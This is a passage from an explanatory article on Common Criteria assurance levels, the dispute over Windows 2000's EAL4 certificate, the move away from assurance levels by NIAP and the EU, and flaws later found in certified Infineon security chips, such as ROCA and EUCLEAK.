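The larger change at EAL5 is that the whole security functionality must have well-structured internals. The developer states the criteria for "well structured" and shows that the product meets them. For ordinary software, these are usually that each module does one job and depends on other modules as little as possible. Suppose each copy of the front end has its own code for raising the failure count, written by different people over the years. The server could fail at EAL5 even if the lockout works flawlessly. If the developer moves all counting into one module, the evaluator can learn how the server counts failures by reading only that module.

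At levels 1 to 4, evaluators accept the design as the developer made it, and the developer must supply enough documents to explain it. EAL5 limits which designs are acceptable, on the grounds that some are too tangled for anybody to analyse. The standard describes the result as "a more structured (and hence analysable) architecture". The Anderson panel had made a similar demand of the reference monitor.

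This is also why the standard expects a product at EAL5 to have been planned for that level from the start. For developers who do this, the extra cost over other rigorous development is unlikely to be large, according to the standard. The cost could be higher for a company with a finished product, which might have to reorganise working code and test it all again.

### EAL6: simple code and a formal model

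At EAL6, the developer maps all the source code of the security functionality, rather than a sample of it, to the design description. The modules compared therefore no longer depend on the evaluator's selection. Every module, whatever its role, now needs a semiformal description.

The design must also be layered and simple. In a layered design, each part calls only parts below it. The login server's front end would call the checker, the checker would call the store, and the store would call neither. An evaluator can then understand the store alone and use that knowledge to understand the checker. If the store also called the checker, they would have to understand both at once.

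Simplicity matters because the number of possible paths grows quickly as conditions are added. A routine with ten independent yes-or-no conditions in sequence has 1,024 possible paths. If the checker has special cases for test accounts, old versions of the phone app and staff working abroad, each one can double the number of paths on which the count might fail to go up. Removing five of the ten conditions leaves the evaluator with 32 paths.

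The other new element is a formal model of the security policy. ANSSI (2022), the French cybersecurity agency, explains that the developer turns the product's security objectives into formal properties and proves that the modelled features have them. For the login server, the three mathematical rules would be the features, and one of the properties would be the theorem that nobody can get into a locked account until an administrator unlocks it. The evaluator follows the proof and also judges whether the theorem expresses the objective the developer stated in words, which no proof can establish.

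A model is useful only for the functions it includes, and the rules on what it must include have changed. Version 2.3 of the Common Criteria required developers to model at least the access control and information flow policies, if the state of the art allowed. Version 3.1 let developers choose which policies to model, and ANSSI points out that laboratories then had no criterion for objecting to the choice. A developer could have omitted the lockout from the model, and an evaluator who thought it the riskiest function in the product could not have failed the evaluation for that omission.

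Under the 2022 edition, developers must now model the entire security functionality, according to the Joint Interpretation Library's *SPM interpretation for [CC:2022] transition* (2024), which is guidance used by European certification bodies. They may confine the model to the parts of a target that need one only if different parts have different assurance requirements. The same document warns that developing and proving a complete model can be challenging for complex products. But the 2022 description of EAL6 still refers to a formal model of "select" security policies, so anyone who reads only that description will underestimate the work.

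The standard intends EAL6 for premium products that protect valuable assets in high-risk situations, where the value of the assets justifies the additional cost.

### EAL7: a formal design

At EAL7 the developer adds formal versions of the functional specification and the high-level design, with a proof that the two correspond. Evaluators repeat all the developer's tests instead of a sample, and the tests must extend to the implementation.

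A correspondence proof could expose the login server's flaw. The formal specification treats each attempt as one step. Suppose the formal design describes it as the program performs it, with reading and writing as separate operations. Let the count stand at 4 when two guesses arrive together, A with a wrong password and B with the right one:

| Step | Guess A (wrong) | Guess B (correct) | Count in the store |
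|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 4 | | 4 |
| 2 | | Reads 4 | 4 |
| 3 | | Accepted, writes 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Refused, writes 5 | | 5 |

B gets in and the account ends up locked. The specification allows two outcomes, depending on which guess comes first. If A is first, the count reaches 5 and the server refuses B. If B is first, the server accepts it and resets the count to 0, and A then raises it to 1. In neither order does the server accept B and end with a count of 5, so the design violates the specification. A developer who attempts the proof will get stuck at this point and find out why.

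However, the proof depends on an accurate design description. If the developer writes the formal design as though the store read and updated the count in one step, the proof succeeds but the flaw remains in the code. The formal work at EAL7 stops at the high-level design, and neither EAL7 nor the Orange Book's class A1 requires a proof about the source code.

CCMB's evaluation methodology contains little guidance on the formal parts. Its entry for the semiformal functional specification fills about six pages, while the entry for the formal one fits on a single page. The entry for the formal design is also about a page long, compared with eight for the semiformal design. EAL7 evaluators have to get most of their method from elsewhere, such as their national certification body, and two laboratories might reasonably work differently.

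The standard also describes EAL7 as practical, for now, only for products with tightly focused security functionality that lends itself to extensive formal analysis. A device that lets data pass in only one direction might be such a product. The lockout by itself would qualify, but a complete login server with password recovery, several kinds of client and an administrators' console probably wouldn't.

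### Attackers, assets and cost

At EAL2 and EAL3, the evaluator's vulnerability analysis must show that the product resists attackers with basic attack potential. The requirement rises to enhanced-basic at EAL4, moderate at EAL5, and high at EAL6 and EAL7. Moving from EAL2 to EAL3, or from EAL6 to EAL7, therefore gives the buyer more evidence that the product resists attackers of the same strength.

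A basic attacker could easily write a short script that sends fifty guesses at once and run it in an evening, so the login server should already fail at EAL2. But an EAL2 evaluator has to find the flaw from tests and an outline of the design, without the code that an EAL4 evaluator can read. When a flaw is easy to exploit but hard to spot from outside, the evaluator may need much deeper access than the attacker's skill would suggest.

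The Common Criteria give buyers little help in choosing a level. The descriptions of EAL2 to EAL5 mostly concern how much work the developer must do. For buyers they are nearly circular; EAL3, for example, is for people who require "a moderate level of independently assured security". Only the entries for EAL1, EAL6 and EAL7 mention the seriousness of the threats or the value of the assets. The criteria include nothing like the Pentagon's risk index, so a company buying a payroll server would have to decide for itself whether payroll needs moderate or high assurance.

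### The tools that build the product

Because customers run a compiled version of the source code that evaluators read, the Common Criteria has a family of requirements (ALC_TAT) for compilers and other development tools. It first applies at EAL4.

At EAL4 the developer lists the tools and supplies documentation that defines the meaning of every statement in the source code and of the chosen tool options. These definitions can matter a great deal for the lockout. Suppose the programmer tried to prevent the flaw by raising the count in a single line, `count = count + 1`. Whether the machine carries out that line as one uninterrupted step depends on the language, the compiler and the hardware. If the documentation leaves the question open, an evaluator cannot tell from the line alone whether another guess can be processed before the update finishes.

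From EAL5 the developer must also state which coding standards the programmers follow, and the evaluator checks whether they follow them. At EAL6 and EAL7 this applies to all parts of the product, including code from outside suppliers. EAL5 also requires the developer to keep its development tools under version control, so that it can tell which compiler produced a given release.

None of this requires anyone to examine the compiler's code. A compiler with clear documentation and a hidden bug could satisfy the EAL7 requirements and still turn a correct lockout into a faulty one. Testing the finished product is the main defence. Under a newer family (ALC_TDA), developers must keep track of the exact files that went into the product, and its strictest component requires them to regenerate the product from those files with well-defined tools. No level includes this family, so an evaluator applies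 it only if the developer chooses to add it.

### The 2022 and 2026 editions

Most of the component names date from version 3.1. CCMB's *Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation, Part 3* (2012), an edition of that version, has the same seven levels, but its family for formal models is titled "Security policy modelling". The family is now titled "Formal TSF model", where TSF stands for the security functionality of the target, which fits the wider scope that developers now have to model. The 2022 revision also moved the levels into a separate document, Part 5.

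ISO/IEC published a second edition of Part 5 in April 2026. Every level keeps the same component numbers. The stated changes are revised terminology and corrected mistakes. For example, the contents page of the 2022 edition calls EAL5 "Semi-formally verified designed and tested", and the new edition drops "verified". In the catalogue of components, published in May, ISO/IEC restored a developer action in the component for the formal model. This affects only EAL6, EAL7 and products whose developers add that component voluntarily.

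Evaluators have had more to learn from corrections to the 2022 text. CCMB's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) is 263 pages long, with well over a hundred on the evaluation manual.

Version 3.1 of the criteria is also still in use. The evaluation laboratory atsec (2023) lists 30 June 2024 as the last date on which certification bodies would accept most new evaluations under it, and 31 December 2026 for products that claim *exact conformance* to a ready-made statement of requirements. A buyer comparing two EAL6 certificates therefore needs to know the edition as well as the level, because under version 3.1 the developer may have proved properties of only a few chosen policies.

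### The plus sign

Many certificates carry a plus sign, as in EAL4+, which means the developer has *augmented* the level, either by adding a component from a family that the level leaves out or by replacing one with a stricter component from the same family. The developer has to justify what the addition contributes. The standard doesn't recognise a claim to a level minus one of its components. Developers who claim exact conformance can't augment a level.

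The plus sign in a rating such as EAL4+ doesn't show what the developer added, and the additions vary widely. One common choice is flaw remediation (ALC_FLR), which covers the developer's procedures for handling flaws reported after the evaluation. No level includes it, so even an EAL7 product has no evaluated procedure for repairing such flaws unless the developer has added one. For a login server that will face attackers for ten years, such a procedure may be more useful than a stricter notation in the design documents.

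Another developer might keep the rest of EAL4 but replace its vulnerability analysis with the strictest one, AVA_VAN.5. That product has to resist attackers with high attack potential, while a plain EAL5 product only has to resist those with moderate potential. The EAL5 product has better-structured code and a more precise design description, but a buyer mainly worried about skilled attackers could reasonably prefer the EAL4 product.

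## Windows 2000 at level 4 and the move away from levels

Microsoft earned its first Common Criteria certificate in October 2002, for Windows 2000, at EAL4 plus the strictest component for flaw remediation. Microsoft (2002) described the work as a "multiyear, multimillion-dollar commitment", and it took three years, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows 2000 achieves Common Criteria security certification* (2002). The company had a commercial reason to finish. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), an audit of the US scheme for Congress, explains that a federal policy that took effect in July 2002 required US agencies, with some exceptions, to buy evaluated security products for their national security systems.

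Critics disputed the certificate's value within days. Over the following years, the US scheme stopped using levels, and governments reduced the range of certificates they would accept from one another.

### What the Windows certificate covered

Two US government agencies founded the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), the American certification body, in 1997. NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002) lists SAIC, a large contractor, as the evaluator. The Aerospace Corporation monitored SAIC's work for NIAP.

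The target of evaluation covered the Professional, Server and Advanced Server editions, with Service Pack 3 and one further patch, and the Intel-type computers they ran on. It also included networked machines, which the C2 rating for Windows NT had not, along with the central directory of users, file encryption and protected network links. A customer who installed a later service pack was, strictly speaking, running a version that SAIC hadn't evaluated.

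Microsoft claimed conformance to a *protection profile*, a reusable statement of security requirements for one type of product. The profile was the National Security Agency's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (CAPP, 1999), a Common Criteria version of the Orange Book's class C2. Luman (2002) pointed out in the mailing-list discussion *Windows 2000 declared secure* that CAPP sets only a minimum level. That minimum was EAL3, and Microsoft chose EAL4.

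NIAP assumed what it called "a relatively benign environment". All the information on the system has the same sensitivity, and every user is authorised for that sensitivity, though not for every file. Users may still try to get around the controls. Administrators are competent and honest, access to the machines is physically restricted, and every part of the network follows the same security rules under one management. An office network with no outside connections could meet these conditions, but a server on the public Internet couldn't, because the rest of the Internet isn't under the same management.

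SAIC's evidence included design documents and Microsoft's test plans, test results and vulnerability assessment. The sec-certs database, which holds data extracted from certificates, also lists the assurance components. They include a description of individual modules, an independent search for vulnerabilities, and a source code component that then required only a subset of the code.

EAL4 requires evaluators to repeat only a sample of the developer's tests, but SAIC ran Microsoft's entire automated suite on five configurations, from a stand-alone workstation to a domain controller, the server that manages a network's accounts. It ran each manual test on one configuration and wrote new tests where it thought Microsoft's were missing or weak. SAIC concluded that its own tests and Microsoft's together covered all the security functionality.

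A buyer could learn much less about SAIC's analysis. NIAP wrote only one sentence under its report's heading for evaluator comments, noting that there were none. Part of SAIC's technical report was proprietary, so the public could not find out which parts of the design had worried the evaluators, or whether any had.

### Two requirements that NIAP settled by ruling

Windows 2000 didn't meet CAPP to the letter, and NIAP had to decide twice whether that mattered.

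CAPP listed two ways to let an administrator pick out events of interest. A system could record everything and let the administrator search the records later, or it could record only the kinds of event the administrator had chosen. Windows did the first. Read strictly, CAPP required both, but NIAP ruled that the profile's authors had meant either one. They had listed both because the Common Criteria's format had no way to write "either/or".

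The other requirement was that a product relying on hardware outside the target must have a way to test that the hardware works as assumed. Microsoft and SAIC argued that their target included the hardware, so there was no outside hardware to test. NIAP agreed "after considerable discussion" and counted the requirement as satisfied.

Both rulings are defensible. The ruling on the log follows the evident purpose of the requirement, and the ruling on hardware follows from how Microsoft drew the boundary of the target. But drawing the boundary more widely removed a requirement, which a buyer wouldn't expect from a larger target. Orange Book vendors had complained that interpretations always added work. These interpretations removed some, which a buyer would learn only by reading the appendix.

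### Shapiro's case against the certificate

Jonathan Shapiro studied operating system security at Johns Hopkins University. Shapiro, in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, argued that the government had just confirmed what security experts had said for years about Windows. His reasoning had five steps:

1. A level expresses confidence that a product meets some set of requirements, so it is useless to a buyer who doesn't know the requirements. A program that reliably paints the screen red could earn EAL4, and it would be no good to somebody who needs a black screen.
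2. The requirements for Windows 2000 came from CAPP, whose authors intended it for a non-hostile, well-managed group of users, and for protection against "inadvertent or casual" attempts to break in.
3. Customers who connect to the Internet, read email or install software from developers they can't fully trust face worse threats than that.
4. At EAL4, evaluators review the design documents against undemanding criteria and inspect essentially none of the code. Shapiro compared it to an accounting audit that checks that the paperwork is all there but never checks the numbers.
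5. So the certificate gives buyers good reason to believe that Windows meets an inadequate set of requirements. A higher level would only have made them surer of it.

The first three steps are strong. NIAP's assumptions exclude a network with outsiders on it, and by 2002 few customers can have run Windows on a network without them. In *Windows 2000 declared secure*, Hughes (2002) objected that CAPP calls the risk in its environment "moderate". Shapiro called the word a kind of grade inflation. He thought people in the Common Criteria community feared that assurance would look impossibly hard and so gave their categories slightly flattering names.

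Shapiro's fourth step is partly wrong. He wrote that an EAL4 evaluation doesn't have to examine the software at all, but the standard's definition of the level, which Hughes quoted, includes examining a subset of the implementation. That subset could be a small fraction of an operating system, so "essentially none" may have been close to the truth for Windows. But SAIC also ran all of Microsoft's automated tests on the finished product, and the comparison with an audit that ignores the numbers leaves this out.

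The fourth step also conflicts with the fifth. Shapiro claims that EAL4 gives a buyer no information about the quality of the software, but also that it gives "reasonably strong confidence" that the software meets CAPP. His conclusion doesn't depend on the fourth step, because customers would have been exposed to attackers whom CAPP left out even if SAIC had read every line of code.

Shapiro acknowledged that CAPP was the most complete profile available for operating systems and that commercial Unix systems were no better. Jarvis (2004), a blogger, disputed the first claim, pointing out that a stricter profile existed, based on the Orange Book's class B1. Jarvis agreed with Shapiro, however, that Microsoft couldn't have hoped to meet it.

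Shapiro was promoting his own design, a small research system called EROS, which he expected to reach EAL7 eventually. He believed that evaluation could not fix the worst problems in Windows and Unix because they lay in the systems' design. In the mailing-list discussion, he also called for stronger requirements in the standard and for quantitative tests to supplement the evaluation process.

### The defence

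Defenders of the certificate replied that Shapiro was attacking a claim nobody had made. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) compared certification to a consumer magazine's seal of approval. Certification confirms that a product has the features its maker advertises and that a customer can configure it to match a particular profile, but the buyer must decide whether those features are the right ones. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) quotes a similar explanation, that a higher level doesn't necessarily mean more security. NIAP's report also states that it is neither an endorsement nor a warranty.

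The defence is a correct reading of the documents, and it agrees with the first step of Shapiro's argument. The disagreement is about what buyers would make of the result. Microsoft's announcement quoted Richard Clarke, who chaired the President's Critical Infrastructure Protection Board, as calling the certificate "a great step forward" that gave customers more assurance. A buyer who read only that could easily miss the assumption of a benign environment. The buyers who most need a certificate, because they can't judge a product themselves, are the least likely to work through a security target, a profile and an appendix of rulings.

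### What evaluations cost and what they found

Microsoft spent three years and millions of dollars on the evaluation of Windows 2000, an unusually large product. GAO reports that vendors generally negotiated the fee with one of ten accredited laboratories, and that the price depended on the laboratory and the level. The price also depended on the product's structure, because evaluators may be able to examine less of a product if a few modules perform all its security functions.

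Laboratory officials told GAO that vendors needed about six months on average to produce the required documents before any testing could start. A vendor that kept its documents up to date could have later versions evaluated faster and more cheaply. Estimates of the total time differed partly because vendors counted from the day they decided to seek a certificate, while laboratories counted from the day they signed the contract.

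A Cisco director told Route Fifty (*GAO*, 2006) that evaluation should ideally take no more than six months, and that products could be obsolete by the time they were approved. Of 18 federal agencies that had bought evaluated products, 10 had found it difficult. All 10 said the listed products weren't the current versions, and 7 said that products they needed weren't listed.

The number of products in evaluation at NIAP also grew, from about 20 in 2002 to 142 in February 2006. In 2005 NIAP lost about ten of the specialists who check the laboratories' work, and a replacement needed one to two years of training.

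NIAP officials said that evaluations found flaws in nearly every product and led to two or three fixes on average. One laboratory found mistakes in the documentation of all 90 products it had evaluated. Six of the seven vendors that GAO visited said that evaluation had improved how they develop software. However, a vendor could also deal with a flaw by taking the affected feature out of the evaluation, and the product could then be certified and sold with the flaw still in it.

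GAO's main criticism was that nobody had measured whether any of this made products more secure. NIAP hadn't collected the laboratories' findings because of confidentiality agreements with vendors. It therefore couldn't tell whether those two or three fixes were for serious weaknesses, or whether evaluators found them by reading the design or by running tests. GAO recommended that NIAP consider collecting such figures, and the Defense Department agreed.

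### Why governments stopped paying for depth

By then some of the governments in the Common Criteria had their own doubts. Lipner dates these doubts to about 2005, after evaluated products had done no better under attack than others. The member governments considered several alternatives and, by his account, concluded that the detailed examinations, with all the design documents they required, had brought no benefit.

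Lipner wasn't a neutral observer, since he went on to create Microsoft's secure development process, a rival way of getting assurance. The conclusion he reports is also broader than the evidence for it. GAO had found that the US scheme had no data on effectiveness. Most evaluations were at EAL4 or lower, where evaluators relied mainly on the vendors' documents and read little or no code. A poor record at those levels is good evidence against that kind of examination, but weaker evidence against having skilled people study a design closely, which the scheme seldom paid for.

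Finding out would have been expensive, and the governments narrowed the task instead. Lipner describes the new approach as specifying a product's security features narrowly, along with the tests that verify them.

NIAP stopped accepting products based on an assurance level. A vendor must now claim conformance to a profile that NIAP has approved for that type of product, such as firewalls or mobile phones, and the certificate carries no EAL. Most of these profiles start from general requirements close to those of EAL1, then add specific instructions for checking each feature.

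In March 2014 NIAP applied the same thinking to operating systems. According to Lipner, it announced that broad evaluations of general-purpose operating systems didn't provide enough security benefit to justify their cost, and that it would only run tightly specified tests of particular features. An evaluation like the one SAIC performed for Windows 2000 was no longer available in the United States.

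### The 2014 limit on mutual recognition

Governments that use the Common Criteria have agreed to accept one another's certificates, so that a vendor needs only one evaluation to sell in many countries. In 2006 the agreement had 22 members and covered certificates up to EAL4. According to the GAO audit, in the United States the National Security Agency itself had to test the parts of a product that went beyond that level.

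The members replaced the agreement in 2014. They now recognise a certificate only up to EAL2, plus flaw remediation, unless the product conforms to a *collaborative protection profile*. An international group of vendors, laboratories and governments writes such a profile, which can include requirements from as high as EAL4. If the login server's developer earned an EAL4 certificate without such a profile in one country today, the other members would only have to accept the EAL2 part and could disregard the evaluator's work on the source code.

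The limit makes some sense. Two laboratories that run the same scripted test should get the same result, and a foreign government can check the script. It is much harder for that government to judge whether an evaluator read the right part of the code and understood it.

### Exact conformance and prescribed tests

The 2022 edition of the Common Criteria made two parts of this approach standard. One is *exact conformance*, under which the developer must meet every mandatory requirement of the profile, may choose among any optional ones, and may not add anything else. This rule would have forbidden the enhancements that Microsoft added to CAPP. The edition also lets a profile mark requirements as optional or as dependent on a choice, so CAPP could now include the "either/or" that it had lacked.

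The other is a framework for *evaluation activities*, which replace the evaluation manual's general work units with specific steps for one requirement. A profile for login servers might require the evaluator to set the limit on failed logins to five, enter five wrong passwords and confirm that the correct password no longer works. It might also require the product's manual to explain how an administrator changes the limit.

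Fixed tests make results repeatable and comparable. Every laboratory performs the same steps on every login server, so a buyer can compare two certificates without asking how diligent each evaluator was. The developer can run the tests before paying for an evaluation, and should need less time to prepare. If a member of the group that writes the profile has seen a server let through fifty simultaneous password guesses, the group can add a test for this that every later product will have to pass.

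Until somebody adds it, every laboratory will pass the faulty server, whereas an EAL4 evaluator who reads the code might notice the flaw.

Some flaws come from one product's design, and a group writing tests for all login servers is unlikely to foresee them. One example is the server that treats a missing count as zero. Someone who had studied its design might think to make the store fail, but no scripted test would cover this unless the group had already come across such a server.

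It is hard to know how much of this open-ended analysis took place under the old system. SAIC used its judgement to write tests that Microsoft had missed, but the evaluators spent much of their time on documents. If Lipner is right, evaluators seldom made good use of the opportunity for such analysis. But NIAP's decision also removed that opportunity for evaluators who would have used it well.

### The European scheme

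The European Union kept the deeper examinations. Its Common Criteria scheme, the EUCC, has applied since 27 February 2025 and replaced member states' national schemes for the same products. National certification bodies had until February 2026 to finish evaluations already under way. The scheme is voluntary unless another law requires a certificate.

The EUCC has two levels of its own, "substantial" and "high", and sets them by the strictness of the vulnerability analysis. EU law describes the attackers behind each. "Substantial" concerns known risks and attackers with limited skills and resources, while "high" concerns state-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources. Under the Common Criteria's rules, each grade of vulnerability analysis also brings in the design evidence that it depends on:

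| Vulnerability analysis | EUCC level | Attack potential the product must resist | Least design evidence the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Substantial | Basic | Basic description of the interfaces |
| AVA_VAN.2 | Substantial | Basic | Also the main parts and the security architecture |
| AVA_VAN.3 | High | Enhanced-basic | Also the individual modules and the source code |
| AVA_VAN.4 | High | Moderate | Same as for AVA_VAN.3 |
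| AVA_VAN.5 | High | High | Same as for AVA_VAN.3 |

A "high" certificate therefore always means that the evaluator used the source code to look for weaknesses. The scheme generally reserves the two strictest grades for product types that have an agreed method of attack testing, such as smart cards. Only a public authority, or a body it has approved for the purpose, can issue a "high" certificate. Certificates last at most five years, and the holder must monitor the product for new vulnerabilities during that time.

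Basing the level on vulnerability analysis links it more closely to risk than an EAL does. Buyers can start from the attackers they expect, and that choice determines the design evidence. But the scale is coarse. A product that resists only enhanced-basic attackers and one that resists the most capable both count as "high", so buyers still need to look up the grade.

NIAP, the American scheme, is partway through changing from version 3.1 of the Common Criteria to the 2022 edition, and its evaluations claim exact conformance. If a login server earned an EAL4 certificate this year, it would rate "high" in Europe because EAL4 includes AVA_VAN.3. NIAP wouldn't list the server on the basis of EAL4 and would evaluate it only against an approved profile.

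## High-level certificates and the flaws found later

Security chips are a fairer test of deep evaluation than operating systems, because governments seldom paid to have operating systems examined closely. These processors hold the secret keys in identity cards, passports and login tokens, and their makers routinely seek certificates at EAL5 or EAL6. Eurosmart (2022), an industry association, notes that EU rules usually require the software in chip-based identity documents to reach at least EAL4 with the strictest vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.5. Even so, evaluators had many times passed chips from the German manufacturer Infineon in which outside researchers later found two serious flaws.

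### Weak keys in Estonia's identity cards

RSA, a common method of digital signature, depends on two large prime numbers. The card keeps the primes secret and publishes their product, and anyone who could work out the primes could sign as the cardholder. Searching for large primes is slow on a small chip, so Infineon's library considered only numbers of a special form, which left far fewer candidates than the key length implied.

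Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017) showed in *ROCA* that an attacker could recover the private half of a vulnerable key from the public half alone. They estimated the computing cost at $20,000 to $40,000 for a 2,048-bit key and $40 to $80 for a 1,024-bit key. They found about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought there might be a hundred to a thousand times as many.

The weakness had been present in devices certified at EAL5+ since at least 2012, and the flawed routine was inside the target of evaluation. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), a study of the Common Criteria's published records, found chip certificates that list the RSA library by its exact version number. Evaluators at EAL5 have the source code, so they could have read the routine. Laboratories keep the records of their work confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the evaluators read it.

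Even someone who read the code might not have objected to the shortcut. Ansper and Buldas (2017) explained in *Attacks against RSA and its Implementations*, a talk given during the Estonian crisis, that nobody knew of any weakness in such shortcuts when the chip was certified. They also argued that certificates only confirm that a product implements certain functions according to its specification. This understates what a chip evaluation involves. Evaluators also search for vulnerabilities, so a laboratory that had understood the shortcut would have had to fail the chip.

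Nemec and colleagues noticed the pattern without opening a chip or reading its code, while analysing a large number of keys that they had generated on various smart cards for an earlier project. A laboratory could have run the same statistics on a card's keys at any assurance level, including EAL1, if somebody had thought to check whether the primes looked random.

The researchers who found the flaw told Infineon at the start of February 2017 and agreed to wait eight months before publishing. In June, an Austrian provider's incident memo went to all EU member states and named two affected products. Estonia's card was not one of them, but it used the same library on a different certified chip. Janovsky and colleagues followed the references from the two named products to their chips and then to more than a hundred other certificates, but did not reach the Estonian card.

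The government learned of the problem in late August, according to IT Pro's *Ex-Estonian president*, or in early September, according to Janovsky and colleagues. Municipal elections were close, and Estonians could vote online with the cards. RIA's *Study Summary Reveals No New Information Regarding ID Card* reported that when the findings came out, the police saw no reason to suspend the cards' digital certificates, the electronic credentials that let a holder sign. But on 3 November the authorities blocked the affected cards and began issuing new credentials. Officials had found no sign of identity theft, according to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017).

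The history of the Common Criteria certificates is harder to trace. Schemes don't publish the reason a certificate ended, so an outsider can't tell a withdrawal from a planned expiry. The German certification body, BSI, certified one of the affected chips again in 2020, at EAL6+. That certificate also covered Infineon's code for elliptic-curve signatures, where a researcher later found another flaw.

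### A timing leak that passed about 80 evaluations

Elliptic-curve signatures are a newer alternative to RSA. For each signature, the chip draws a fresh random number, which must stay secret because anyone who learns it can calculate the private key. Roche (2024) found in *EUCLEAK* that the time taken by one step of Infineon's calculation depended on this number, and that the variation showed in the chip's electromagnetic emissions. An unintended leak through timing, power use or radiation is called a *side channel*. Exploiting this one takes a few minutes of physical access to the device, specialist equipment and considerable skill.

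Roche estimates that the vulnerable code went through about 80 evaluations between 2010 and 2024, at AVA_VAN.4 for chips that protect a computer's start-up and AVA_VAN.5 for the rest. He demonstrated the attack on two products, found strong signs of the weakness in two more, and inferred that it was in every version of the library. Infineon neither confirmed nor denied this.

The figure also overstates how many independent examinations the code received. Roche's counts add up to 77 certification reports for 19 chip models, because manufacturers have the same chip evaluated again every few years. Janovsky and colleagues note that the same laboratory usually does the repeat evaluations. A team that has already accepted a routine has little reason to question it again.

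Evaluators missed the flaw even though, as Roche points out, the laboratories have the source code during an evaluation. The chip in the YubiKey, a login token that he attacked, held an EAL6+ certificate from 2018. At that level evaluators aren't limited to a sample of the code, which might have left out the flawed routine. The evaluation also covered the right kind of threat, since AVA_VAN.5 assumes highly capable attackers.

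Two things probably made the routine look safe. First, it used a version of Euclid's algorithm, which is very old, and Roche knew of no earlier side-channel attack on that version. He quotes a 2020 paper that called it safe to the best of its authors' knowledge but also described its resistance as an open problem. Second, Infineon had added a standard countermeasure, which disguises the secret number by multiplying it by a random one. An evaluator checking for a countermeasure would have found it, but the random number was too short to hide the secret properly.

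Roche had first attacked the main calculation in the signature, without success. The whole project took him two years, with long pauses. That suggests the chip was well defended where attackers were known to look. The security company Cryptography Research (2015) makes the general point in its slides that "standardized reviews will catch standardized attacks", and warns that a checklist can't replace a reviewer who thoroughly understands each attack.

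Infineon had a working patch by July 2024. When Roche published in September, the patched library had not, to his knowledge, passed a Common Criteria evaluation, and most devices already in use couldn't be updated. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, some products that BSI had certified apparently contained the flaw and needed recertification with new software. BSI said the German identity card was not vulnerable. Roche advised owners of affected login tokens to keep using them because they still protect against phishing.

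Infineon offered him a patched chip to test, but he declined because he thought it would be hard to confirm the repair without the source code. He left that to the laboratories. He still considered their access to the code necessary for the check, even though the evaluations had missed the flaw for 14 years.

### What the published vulnerabilities show

Two cases are too few to show whether products certified at higher levels have fewer flaws on average. Janovsky and colleagues, whose team includes some of ROCA's discoverers, tried to measure this. They collected 5,356 Common Criteria certificates, 1,631 of them active and the rest archived. They then used a program to compare each product's maker, name and version with entries in the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of security flaws. When they checked 100 of the matched certificates by hand, 89 per cent of the matches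 were correct.

The program found at least one recorded vulnerability for 362 certificates. The most common types of flaw were much the same as in open-source software, with buffer overflows first. Race conditions, the type of flaw that let fifty simultaneous guesses through the login server, ranked tenth.

The main comparison of assurance levels covers only vulnerabilities that became public while a certificate was valid. It also excludes smart cards, where very deep evaluation is most common, because the database recorded just two distinct flaws for them, one of which was ROCA.

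They used Spearman's rank correlation (ρ), which runs from −1 to 1. A value of −1 would mean that a higher level always went with fewer or milder flaws, and 0 would mean no consistent relation.

| Requirement | ρ with number of flaws | ρ with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation Assurance Level | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Functional specification (ADV_FSP) | −0.06 | −0.24 |
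| Test coverage (ATE_COV) | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Scope of configuration management (ALC_CMS) | −0.07 | −0.35 |

The correlation between EAL and the number of flaws is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the correlation with severity is unlikely to be due to chance. Squaring the severity correlation of −0.28 gives 0.08, so the level accounts for roughly 8 per cent of the variation in severity rankings, although Janovsky and colleagues call the severity correlations strong. These correlations are based on at most 362 certificates, because only products with a recorded flaw have a severity.

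Configuration management is the developer's system for tracking a product's parts and versions. It correlates with severity as closely as vulnerability analysis does, although evaluators can check it without learning how the product works. The correlations may therefore partly reflect orderly developers, who would have written better software even without an evaluator. The researchers examined only the nine families of requirements that had enough data. These didn't include the design description or the source code, so the results provide little evidence on whether reading a design or its code is worthwhile.

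Newer figures are scarce. Patel, a former evaluator, classifies evaluation failures in *SoK* (2026) but makes no claims about how often each one occurs, and refers readers to Janovsky and colleagues for rates.

### Why the correlations are hard to read

Product size alone could produce a correlation between higher assurance levels and fewer flaws. If programmers left one serious flaw in every 10,000 lines regardless of level, an EAL6 network gateway of 20,000 lines would have two flaws, and an EAL4 operating system of 20 million lines would have 2,000. The higher level would look very effective even though the evaluators had contributed nothing.

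High-level products are also harder to study. Anybody can download an operating system and attack it, but a login token doesn't let its owner choose or see the keys inside. Roche had to find an older smart card with a similar chip that would run his own programs, and learn how Infineon's code behaved on that. Fewer people look for flaws in these products, so fewer are found. A flaw also gets a lower severity score in the database if the attacker needs to hold the device, which is often the case for specialised hardware.

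Many flaws also never reach the database. Chip makers don't treat it as their main reporting channel, and Roche was still waiting for a catalogue number when he published. The matching program found a product record for only 684 certificates, 13 per cent of the total. For most of the others, a count of zero reflects gaps in the database more than the security of the product.

Some distortions make high assurance levels look less effective than they are. A well-known product attracts more researchers, who find more flaws in it. The program also counted every vulnerability in a product, so evaluators are blamed even for flaws in parts that the evaluation excluded.

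A product's EAL appears to be a poor predictor of how many flaws people will later publish about it. The database can't show whether evaluators made the product better, because it would normally have no record of a flaw that they found and the developer fixed before the product went on sale. The laboratories' own findings would be better evidence, but GAO found in 2006 that the American scheme didn't collect them.

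### Three ways to miss a flaw

Sometimes a flaw is in a part that nobody examined. *Factoring RSA keys from certified smart cards* (smartfacts.cr.yp.to) describes Taiwan's citizen cards, which used a chip that BSI had certified at EAL4+. The certification report instructed card makers to process the chip's random numbers further before using them, but the card's software skipped this step in one mode. Ansper and Buldas report that 184 of about two million keys were weak enough for an attacker to break in hours.

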